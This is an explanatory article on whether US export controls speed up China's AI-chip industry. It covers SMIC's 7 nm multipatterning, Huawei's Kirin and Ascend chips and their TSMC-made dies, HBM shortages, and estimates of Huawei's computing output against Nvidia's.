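# Huawei, SMIC and whether US chip controls speed up China's own AI hardware

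## What did Huawei and SMIC build under the controls, and how?

Huawei is a Chinese electronics company based in Shenzhen that sells telecoms equipment, phones and AI processors. It designs its own chips and has mostly relied on foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs, to manufacture them. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. The most advanced one in China is SMIC, whose best production lines are in Shanghai. Nvidia, an American chip designer that also relies on TSMC, sells most of the world's AI chips.

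Since 2019 the United States has tried to keep advanced chips, and the means of making them, away from Huawei and later from China as a whole. Huawei and SMIC have still continued to release new chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others argue that the restrictions speed up China's own industry, while defenders of the restrictions say they keep Chinese output far below demand. The dispute depends largely on what the two companies made and whose machines they used.

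### The controls, 2019 to 2024

The two most important kinds of restriction here have opposite effects on Huawei. Chip controls limit the sale of finished AI chips to China, which removes Huawei's strongest competitor from its home market. Equipment controls limit the sale of chipmaking machines, which makes it harder for Huawei and SMIC to replace that competitor's chips.

| Date | Measure | Kind |
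|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | The US Commerce Department puts Huawei on its Entity List, so US suppliers need a licence to sell to it | Company blacklist |
| 2020 | The department extends the listing to foreign foundries that use US technology, and TSMC stops making Huawei's chips | Foundry services |
| October 2022 | The first country-wide rules block Nvidia's best AI chips and many US chipmaking tools | Chips and equipment |
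| Mid-2023 | The Netherlands restricts some of the printing machines made by the Dutch firm ASML | Equipment |
| October 2023 | The US lowers its performance limits to catch chips that Nvidia had adapted for China | Chips |
| December 2024 | The US restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most leading AI chips | Memory |

Several of these rules had loopholes or came too late. The fullest account is Gregory Allen's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The October 2022 rule restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of links between chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the links, kept the processing power, and legally sold the resulting chips to China for a year. The equipment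 rules also left a gap, because Chinese firms could anticipate them and buy equipment before they took effect.

### The Mate 60 Pro

Until 2020 Huawei was among the first customers for TSMC's newest processes. After it was cut off from TSMC, it had to use 4G-only Qualcomm processors in its flagship phones. At the end of August 2023 it began selling the Mate 60 Pro without publishing any details of its processor.

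TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, bought a Huawei Mate 60 Pro phone and examined its processor. The chip was the Kirin 9000S, designed by Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. Markings on its 107 mm² die (the piece of silicon cut from the wafer) suggested that SMIC had made it. TechInsights measured the spacing of the transistor gates, the fins that carry current through the transistors, and the lowest layers of wiring. The features were finer than those of SMIC's 14 nm process and coarser than those of a 5 nm process, which put the chip in the 7 nm class. These names refer to generations of transistor density, not to the size of any feature on the chip.

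The process was N+2, SMIC's second-generation 7 nm technology. SMIC had run a 7 nm line since July 2021, according to CSIS. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* explained that N+2 was the first Chinese process of this class with everything a complete phone processor needs, including dense on-chip memory cells.

### Printing 7 nm without EUV

The surprise was that SMIC made its chips without the newest kind of lithography machine. Lithography machines use light to copy a pattern from a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The newest ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Only ASML makes them, and export controls have kept all of them out of China, though industry sources told CSIS that ASML was ready to ship some in early 2020. SMIC has older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nm.

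In one exposure a DUV machine can print parallel lines about 80 nm apart, counted from each line to the next. Chipmakers call this distance the pitch. The tightest layers of a 7 nm-class chip need a pitch of roughly 40 nm or less. Multipatterning closes the gap by getting two or four lines out of each printed one:

1. The foundry prints a row of temporary ridges at a pitch the machine can manage.
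2. It coats the ridges with a thin film, then etches the film off the flat surfaces. A thin wall remains on each side of every ridge.
3. It removes the ridges. Two walls now stand where one ridge stood, so the pitch has halved.
4. It etches the pattern of walls into the layer below, or treats the walls as new ridges and repeats steps 2 and 3, which halves the pitch again.
5. It uses further exposures to cut the long parallel lines into the segments the circuit needs.

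*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis of a Huawei phone chip made on SMIC's N+3 process, the successor to N+2. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC printed ridges 128 nm apart and halved the pitch twice to get fins 32 nm apart. The lowest wiring layer, with a pitch of 32.5 nm, also needed two halvings. The paper's comparisons with N+2 imply that the older process's lowest wiring layers had pitches of about 40 to 42 nm, which a single halving can produce. Intel had also reached similar dimensions without EUV.

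Each halving adds rounds of coating and etching, and the cutting exposures add masks. Every pattern has to line up with the ones beneath it to within a few nanometres, and every step can ruin a die. These extra steps may explain why, in CSIS's account, a shortage of American tools for etching, depositing films and inspecting the results limited SMIC's 7 nm output in late 2024, even though SMIC had more DUV capacity than it could use.

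Yield, the share of dies that work, is lower for larger chips. If defects land at random with density *D*, the share of dies of area *A* without any is roughly e^(−*DA*). A source told CSIS that when SMIC made Huawei's AI die, which covers about 6.7 cm², about 16 of the 80 on each wafer worked fully, a yield of 20%. That implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. At the same density, about 77% of dies the size of the Kirin 9000S phone chip would have no defects. CSIS puts SMIC's real yield on phone chips at 50 to 70%, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows how the same production line can be tolerable for phone chips and very wasteful for AI chips. The 20% figure is disputed. The *Financial Times* reported about 40% in February 2025, which CSIS's sources rejected.

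### Two readings of one phone

Chinese state media declared the phone a victory in the tech war, TechCentral reported that September, and Western critics took it as proof that the controls had failed. Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, told Congress the same month that the government had no evidence SMIC could make such chips at scale. By April 2024 she had turned to the chip's quality. *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process* (Manners, 2024) quotes her as calling it "years behind" American chips and the controls a success.

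The point about scale no longer holds, at least for phones, because Huawei could not have kept up four years of flagship phones with only token quantities of chips. Sohail reported in *Huawei's Pura 70 Ultra Teardown Reveals The Kirin 9010 Is Mass Produced* that Huawei used the same N+2 process for the Kirin 9010 in 2024. Huawei used N+2 again for the Kirin 9020, then N+3 for the Kirin 9030. On 1 October 2026 it launched the Mate 90 series, whose top model uses the Kirin 9050 Pro. According to Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, this chip bonds an N+3 die face to face with an N+2 die, although neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. The cheaper Mate 90 still uses the Kirin 9030, as Chu (2026) noted in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*, published in the state-run *Global Times*.

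Raimondo's point about quality has held up much better. The Kirin 9000S was made on a less advanced process than Huawei's last TSMC-made flagship chip, which used a 5 nm process three years earlier, in 2020. N+3 has about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, a mature process in the 7 nm family that, unlike N+3, uses EUV. But Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 Pro performs like Android flagships from three years earlier. Apple's small efficiency core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's largest core while using 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's.

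SMIC's 7 nm line started more than a year before the October 2022 equipment rules, and CSIS reports that SMIC bought its DUV machines before the Dutch restrictions took effect. The Mate 60 Pro therefore shows that a ban on EUV alone does not stop a foundry from advancing beyond 14 nm. It is very weak evidence of what the 2022 rules did, because SMIC already had most of what it needed by then.

SMIC has also continued to acquire tools. According to CSIS's sources, two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, bought American tools legally by promising to use them only for older kinds of chip. Around the end of 2024, they sold some of those tools, which they had never used, to SMIC for its 7 nm plant. More tools came from countries that were slower to impose controls. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) notes that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American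 rules about six months late, or never, and that Chinese firms rush to place years' worth of orders in the meantime.

In September 2026 Huawei went further and said that its new phone chip contains no American-made components (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*). That claim covers only the chip's components, so the chip could still have been made on American machines.

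### The Ascend 910, 910B and 910C

Phones showed that SMIC could make small 7 nm dies in quantity. AI chips are harder to make, and Huawei's line, Ascend, has a more complicated history.

The original Ascend 910 came out in 2019. TSMC made it on N7+, its first process to use EUV. The package held one computing die of 456 mm², a second die for input and output, and several stacks of HBM. Huawei was preparing to sell such chips widely in 2020, just as Beijing was ordering government offices and many state firms to drop foreign technology within three years. The foundry cut-off stopped that plan, and CSIS notes that Nvidia benefited.

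For the 910B, Huawei redesigned the computing cores and enlarged the die to 666 mm². The 910C puts two of those dies in one package. A lithography machine can print a single die of at most about 850 mm², so joining dies is the obvious way to make a more powerful chip when the manufacturing process is not improving. It also doubles the silicon in each chip and adds a difficult assembly step. According to CSIS, about a quarter of 910Cs failed at that step in early 2025.

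*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the resulting speeds in trillions of 16-bit operations per second (TFLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, reaches 989 TFLOP/s.

| Chip | Year | Computing silicon | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | 2019 | One die, 456 mm² | 256 |
| Ascend 910B | 2022 | One die, 666 mm² | 376 |
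| Ascend 910C | 2024 | Two dies, 666 mm² each | 752 |

On paper, the 910C has about three quarters of an H100's speed. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly measured about 60% of the H100's speed when running models, and found the chip unattractive for training them.

### Dies from Taiwan

SMIC made none of the 910B samples that anyone is known to have opened, although outside analysts at first assumed that it made the chip. Tom's Hardware reported that assumption alongside the die's measurements, and it was consistent with what the Mate 60 Pro had led people to believe about SMIC.

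Huawei got around the 2020 cut-off by buying about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through Sophgo, another Chinese chip company, according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). Analysts discovered this when they opened a 910B and found that its die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo. TSMC stopped shipments and reported the matter to the authorities, and it maintains that it followed the rules. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei.

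SemiAnalysis puts the total at 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of the 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C. Government officials gave CSIS a lower figure, more than 2 million. Either figure would mean a large leak. At 80 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies take at least 36,000 wafers, even if every die works. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues described a $1 billion fine for TSMC as definite, but three months later Blablová and Rahman described an investigation that could lead to one.

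Patel and colleagues wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained both 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights later took apart several more 910Cs and again found TSMC dies, along with memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix.

Washington has since tightened the rules for foundries twice. A January 2025 rule lets them make advanced chips only for designers on an approved list. A November 2026 rule bars them from relying on a customer's own description of a chip's performance. TSMC reportedly responded to the second rule by pausing shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, 2026).

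### How many 910 dies did SMIC make?

SMIC may have made very few of the dies for Huawei's 910B and 910C chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), raises the possibility that TSMC made the vast majority of them, or even all. McGuire points to Huawei's published plans, in which the next chip, the Ascend 950, has less processing power than the 910C. He reasons that Huawei would have little reason to release a less powerful chip if it could get plenty of 910C dies from SMIC.

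The design of the 950 partly supports this. The research institute Epoch AI notes that Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² to two of about 400 mm², and thinks yield at SMIC is the likely reason. By the formula above, a defect density that leaves 20% of the larger dies usable would leave about 38% of the smaller ones usable. But the same facts would also fit if SMIC did make 910 dies and threw most of them away.

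SemiAnalysis disagrees. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues described the TSMC dies as a "die bank" that supplied Huawei through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC built up its own production. They forecast that SMIC would have ample capacity by the end of 2025 and that memory would limit production instead. Their forecast is a model of what SMIC's plants could produce, and some of it looks too generous. For instance, they write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would yield millions of Ascend dies a month. At 80 dies a wafer, 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies, of which about 320,000 would work at CSIS's yield.

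SemiAnalysis's own shipment figures are also consistent with McGuire's view. SemiAnalysis puts Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. If a quarter of all packages failed in assembly, Huawei would have used 2.6 to 3.0 million dies, which is close to the 2.9 million that TSMC supplied. So Huawei needed at most a small number of SMIC dies for the Ascends it shipped in those two years.

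It is harder to believe that SMIC made none, because CSIS's source gave a specific count of working 910B dies per SMIC wafer, which suggests that SMIC was running those wafers. Teardowns can't settle the question, because they cover only a handful of the hundreds of thousands of chips, and Huawei had good reason to use the better Taiwanese dies first. Huawei's target of up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026 doesn't help much either, because it includes dies already in inventory, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. It seems fair to guess that SMIC made few up to 2025.

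A 910C with dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea is evidence that Huawei could evade a foundry ban, and Huawei could not have built it if the ban had worked. People on both sides still cite the 910C as a sign of how far China has come without foreign help. Its design is Chinese, and a good one, but the Kirin phone chips are the better guide to what SMIC itself can make, and their dies are about a fifth the size of a 910B's. The Ascend 950 is the first real test of SMIC on AI chips, because Huawei has nearly exhausted its stock of Taiwanese dies and Epoch AI expects the new chip to depend much more heavily on SMIC.

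## How much AI computing power can Huawei produce?

Huawei's total output of AI computing power is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the average power of each chip. Huawei trails Nvidia on both. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia makes about four times as many AI chips as Huawei and that the average Nvidia chip is nearly seven times as powerful, which puts Nvidia's total at roughly 25 times Huawei's.

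Epoch adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Chips work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits, so Epoch compares them at 8-bit precision, where an H100 reaches 1.98 petaflops (one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). The 910C has no native 8-bit mode, so Epoch uses its 16-bit speed. A 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, and its successor, the 950, as about 0.51. These figures compare theoretical peak speeds and leave out memory, networking and software.

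### The power of each chip

The 950 comes in two versions with the same computing dies and different memory, because running a language model has two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it produces the answer piece by piece and fetches the model from memory again for each piece. The 950PR has slower memory and suits prefill, while the 950DT has HBM and suits decode and training.

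Caixin Global (2025) reported that in September 2025 Huawei planned to release its next chip, the 960, in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. A year later, Huawei split the 960 into two versions and scheduled both for earlier release, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The table combines the new dates with the chip speeds from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*.

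| Chip | Date | 8-bit speed (petaflops) | 4-bit speed (petaflops) | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | Late 2026 or early 2027 | 1 | 2 | 144 GB at 4 TB/s |
| 960DT | First quarter of 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB at 9.6 TB/s |
| 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 4 | – |
| 970 | 2028 | 4 | 8 | 288 GB at 14.4 TB/s |
| 980 | 2029 | Twice the 970 | Twice the 970 | – |
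| 990 | 2030 | – | – | – |

Nvidia's B300, already on sale, is 6.75 times as fast as the 950 at 4-bit precision (13.5 petaflops against 2). Its memory is only twice as fast as the 950DT's (8 TB/s against 4 TB/s). At the prices Epoch assumes, $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for a 950DT, the two chips provide the same memory speed per dollar. The 950DT is therefore less far behind at decode than its arithmetic speed suggests.

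Epoch made its forecasts before Huawei changed the 960's release date. It expected the performance gap per chip to reach 17.5 times in 2027, comparing Nvidia's 35-petaflop Rubin with the 950. The gap between Rubin and the 960DT would be a little under nine times. But customers may not see that improvement for most of the year, because the large systems Huawei is building around the 960 go on sale only in the third and fourth quarters of 2027, as 董 (2026) reports in *华为全联接大会*. The 970 is still due in 2028, and Epoch expects it to be the first Ascend to come close to the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024. Epoch's longer forecast, that Huawei's chips stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, is therefore still consistent with the new dates.

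Denser transistors will contribute little to Huawei's planned doublings. Epoch thinks SMIC makes both the 950 and the 960 on N+3, and expects the next process, N+4, to fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. TSMC's best process will stay about twice as dense as SMIC's. Most of the fourfold gain between the 950 and the 970 therefore has to come from larger dies or more dies per package, both of which increase losses from defects.

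### Why the 950 has less silicon than the 910C

Huawei's new 950 has two dies, like the 910C, but they are much smaller. McGuire thinks the resulting loss of computing power may be a sign that SMIC and other Chinese foundries are struggling, while Epoch thinks Huawei chose smaller dies to raise yield.

Epoch illustrates the problem with a phone chip, the 137 mm² Kirin 9020, and assumes that 70% of its dies work. With yield = e^(−*DA*), that implies a defect density *D* of −ln(0.70) / 1.37, or about 0.26 per square centimetre. The same density gives these yields for larger dies:

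| Die | Area | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 70% (Epoch's assumption) |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 35% |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 18% |
| Near the largest size a machine can print | 800 mm² | 12% |

A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 140 of the 950's 400 mm² dies or 80 of the 910C's 665 mm² dies. At these yields, about 50 of the 950 dies or 14 of the 910C dies work. Each chip uses two dies, so one wafer is enough for about 25 of the 950 chips or 7 of the 910C chips before assembly losses. A 950 has two thirds of a 910C's computing power, but a wafer of 950s has more than twice the computing power of a wafer of 910Cs.

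McGuire is right that the smaller die is a sign of trouble at SMIC, since Huawei would have had little reason to shrink it if SMIC's yields were high. But a weaker chip does not mean lower total output. Huawei gave up computing power per chip to get many more chips from each wafer, a sensible choice for a company that competes on quantity. It also used some of the remaining area to make the chip easier to program.

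### The number of chips

Epoch builds its estimate for 2026 from the memory Huawei can get.

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |
| **Total** | **1,500,000** | |

The 1.5 million chips expected from Huawei equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, while the 5.9 million chips Epoch expects from Nvidia equal 23 million. Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's, or about 6% at the top of Epoch's range of uncertainty. The chip count agrees with Huawei's own expectations, as the *Wall Street Journal* reported them, but it overstates what China's supply chain can produce alone. The 910Cs, which are less than a third of the chips but provide more than a third of the computing power, need foreign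 memory. The chips with Chinese HBM equal about 120,000 H100s, or half a percent of Nvidia's output.

HBM is scarce because it is hard to make. Manufacturers have to connect the stacked dies with thousands of tiny vertical wires. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron supply Nvidia, and US controls have cut Huawei off from their latest products. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is good at ordinary memory but has only begun to make HBM. Patel and colleagues find it revealing that in the 2025 trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

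A stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hid the shortage for about two years. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, and China gathered 13 million in all. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the 13 million were enough for about 1.6 million chips.

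Epoch estimates how many memory stacks Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, and lost a fifth of its packages in assembly. Making 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight would have used 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, and smuggled memory accounts for the other 150,000 in the table. Epoch derived the smuggling figure from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls it highly speculative.

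Huawei can't simply put the old 16 GB memory stacks into its new chip, the 950DT, because even the smaller 96 GB version needs four 24 GB stacks. That explains why Huawei would still be making 910Cs in 2026.

### After the stockpile

Epoch expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026 and then to depend on two Chinese firms, CXMT and the smaller XMC, and on smugglers. In its model, CXMT starts 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. Huawei's modeled share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

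With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's. Two ratios produce that gap, and they move in opposite directions:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

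Memory is the main limit on Huawei's AI computing power in 2026, but by 2028 the weakness of its chips matters almost as much, so smuggling memory would not let it catch up with Nvidia. Epoch estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would be 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic case for 2030, where China makes 18 times as many high-bandwidth memory (HBM) wafers as at the end of 2026, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia would have produced about seven times that amount in 2028, two years earlier.

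The 960's earlier release barely changes these totals. The 960DT has twice the computing power of a 950DT but three times the memory of the 96 GB version that Epoch expects in 2026. As long as HBM supply limits production, switching to the 960DT would mean making fewer chips without increasing total computing power, unless Huawei also sells it with less memory.

A different reason Epoch's 1% may be too low is that it leaves out chips without HBM. Half of the chips in Epoch's 2026 estimate are 950PRs, and they contribute about three times as much computing power as the ones with Chinese HBM. Epoch left such chips out of later years because Huawei's roadmap included none, but Huawei has since announced a 960PR. If that chip also uses slower memory, and Huawei makes 750,000 of them in 2028, they would add about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's output would then be nearly 2% of Nvidia's, and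 much of it would be suited mainly to prefill.

Epoch assumes that CXMT reaches each year's HBM capacity at the end of that year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These timing assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

### Why the estimates differ

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments alone at 805,000. McGuire used 400,000 as a middle case and 800,000 as a high one.

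Much of the disagreement comes from which chips are counted. Patel and colleagues include every Ascend that Huawei shipped, and most of those could have contained Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. If the Commerce Department meant only chips with dies from Chinese foundries, both figures could be right. But 200,000 looks too low as a count of all Ascends. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 of its large 910C systems. At the standard 384 chips each, those systems alone hold over 384,000 chips.

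Dies and finished chips are also easy to confuse. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could make enough dies in 2025 for about 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but that Huawei lacked the memory to finish them all. McGuire says SemiAnalysis predicted 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. Patel and colleagues' September 2025 article gives nearly the same range, 250,000 to 300,000, but as the number of 910Cs that Chinese HBM could support in 2026.

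For 2026, that figure agrees quite well with Epoch's estimate that Chinese HBM can support 240,000 chips. Epoch's total is much higher, at 1.5 million, because it also includes the 950PR and chips that use foreign memory. Patel and colleagues did not foresee that Huawei would build half its chips around slower memory, because they had dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale use.

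Their view that SMIC's wafer supply no longer limits Huawei holds even at the poor yields in Epoch's example. They estimate that SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026. The 1.07 million 950s in Epoch's model need 2.14 million good dies, or about 43,000 wafers at 50 good dies each. If a quarter of the packages fail in assembly, Huawei would need about 57,000 wafers for the year, or fewer than 5,000 a month. That leaves a wide margin for error, although the estimate of SMIC's capacity covers several processes, and phone chips compete for the same lines.

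The choice of estimate makes little difference to the comparison with Nvidia. McGuire's high case for 2026, 2 million chips, gives Huawei 4% of Nvidia's computing power, about the same as Epoch's estimate. For 2027, he assumed 4 million 950s and got 2%. If all of them were 960s instead, the share would be 4%.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the company can't satisfy demand even in China, according to an interview summary released by Huawei and published in LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). He expects large-scale supply of 950DT systems to start at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, so some of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch assigns to 2026 may reach customers a little later. Huawei also says it is deploying a cluster of 256,000 Ascend 950 cards, and DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs, according to The Straits Times'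 *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If the cluster also uses 950DTs, these two projects need more of them than Epoch expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

### Linking more chips together

Huawei mainly compensates for its weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 of its 910C chips with fast links, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips. For the 950, Huawei designed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system of 8,192 chips. On paper, that many 950s have about as much computing power as 1,200 B300s, or 17 Nvidia racks.

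These links help many weak chips work on one job with less waiting, but they don't add to Huawei's total output. How well this works depends on the network. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can communicate with every other at full speed. Huawei managed the same with 384 chips but can't with 8,192, so it arranges them in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a system. Neighbouring chips have fast connections, while traffic between distant ones shares links that may be congested. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network but, as Epoch notes, has not published the figures that would show how fast distant chips can exchange data.

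Huawei has also scaled back part of this plan. In 2025 it promised an Atlas 960 SuperPoD with 15,488 chips and 30 exaflops at 8-bit precision, as Converge Digest reported. The version it announced in September 2026 has 4,096 chips and 8 exaflops, according to *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026). Huawei says it can still join these systems into clusters of up to a million chips.

Huawei claims that its network raises the training speed of a 100,000-chip cluster from 20% to 35% of its peak, according to 李 (2026) in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*. That would be worth up to 75% more chips. But 20% is a low starting point, so part of the gain would only make up for a weakness not captured by H100-equivalents. Huawei's keynote also cited a larger gain, of 2.75 times, from a simulation in its own laboratory.

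### Better software

Software affects how much of a chip's peak speed a customer gets. Epoch cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as much text per chip when it ran models with one program instead of another. Developers program Nvidia's chips through software called CUDA, and Huawei's counterpart, CANN, is much less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia's.

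CANN has since improved. The 950 supports CUDA's style of programming, which earlier Ascends did not. According to 杨's account of the keynote, Huawei says that more than 40 models have been trained from scratch on Ascends and that 5,200 developers are active in the CANN community each month. Xu called the 950DT's training test results "pretty good" and expects many developers to train on it from 2027. If that happens, Huawei could get noticeably more out of the chips it has, though better software can't replace memory that Huawei is unable to buy.

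### Stacking logic dies

Huawei's longer-term plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack computing dies. Two layers can hold up to twice as many transistors in the same area without a finer process. Some signals can also take a short path between layers instead of a long one across a die, which saves time and power. The layers need a very large number of connections, so the manufacturer joins copper pads on one die directly to pads on the other, a method called hybrid bonding. China is well placed to do this because it has a strong packaging industry and can still import most of the bonding tools.

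The Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip is the first product to use the method. Huawei reports a 54% increase in transistor density, 41% lower power use and a 13% higher top speed. Epoch points out that the power and speed gains come from different settings, so a user can't have both at once.

An AI chip is much harder to stack than a phone chip, partly because an Ascend gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about 10 for a phone chip. Defects are also a bigger problem in a stack because both dies must work. At a yield of 70%, two dies picked at random both work about half the time. The chance that both work is between 1% and 2% for 800 mm² dies and about 12% for dies the size of the 950's. Testing dies before bonding them avoids much of this loss, but each bond can still fail and ruin two good dies.

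Huawei therefore plans to gain experience with LogicFolding in phone chips before first using it in an Ascend chip, the 990, in 2030. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship its own stacked AI chip, Feynman, in 2028, using a process with more than twice N+3's transistor density per layer.

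## Why do Jensen Huang and others say the controls help Huawei?

Jensen Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei the whole Chinese market, which Huawei can use to become a stronger competitor everywhere else. This is the best-known version of the acceleration argument, the claim that export controls make China's AI-chip industry advance faster than it otherwise would. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng have made similar arguments. So have members of the Trump administration, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

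### Huang's statements, 2025 to 2026

On an earnings call in May 2025, Huang said China's AI market was worth $50 billion but "effectively closed" to American companies, and that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition only made them stronger abroad. He also said that year that the controls had failed and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had collapsed. In November he told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race, as Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reported. He complained about new state regulations in America and Beijing's energy subsidies for companies that use Chinese chips. Later that day he softened the prediction, saying China was "nanoseconds behind".

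Huang explained his view at more length at a public event in Washington on 3 December 2025, transcribed in CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). He said that American chips were "generations ahead" but that nobody should doubt China's ability to manufacture. People had predicted that China's AI industry would fall back without American suppliers, but he said this "absolutely has not happened". He said China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20 to 30%, so China would not take long to catch up.

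These growth rates are less alarming for Nvidia than they sound, because Nvidia is growing much faster than the chip industry as a whole. An industry that starts at 4% of its rival's size and doubles every year would need about seven years to catch a rival growing at 25% a year. But Epoch AI's forecasts imply that the computing power Nvidia ships will also roughly double each year, from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to about 100 million in 2028. If Huawei only doubles its output each year, it will stay about as far behind, proportionally, as it is now.

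Huang also told the Washington audience that America had "conceded" the Chinese market. In 2026 he acknowledged that Nvidia's Chinese competitors had become "giants" and said Nvidia had held about 95% of the market before the controls, according to the Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026).

Huang resigned in November 2026 during a scandal over possible chip smuggling and his relationship with a former executive of a Nvidia customer. He returned 11 days later at President Trump's urging. During those 11 days, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping some chips to China, including the H200, a powerful but older model that Washington had approved for sale, and officials from both parties cited the scandal to argue for stricter controls.

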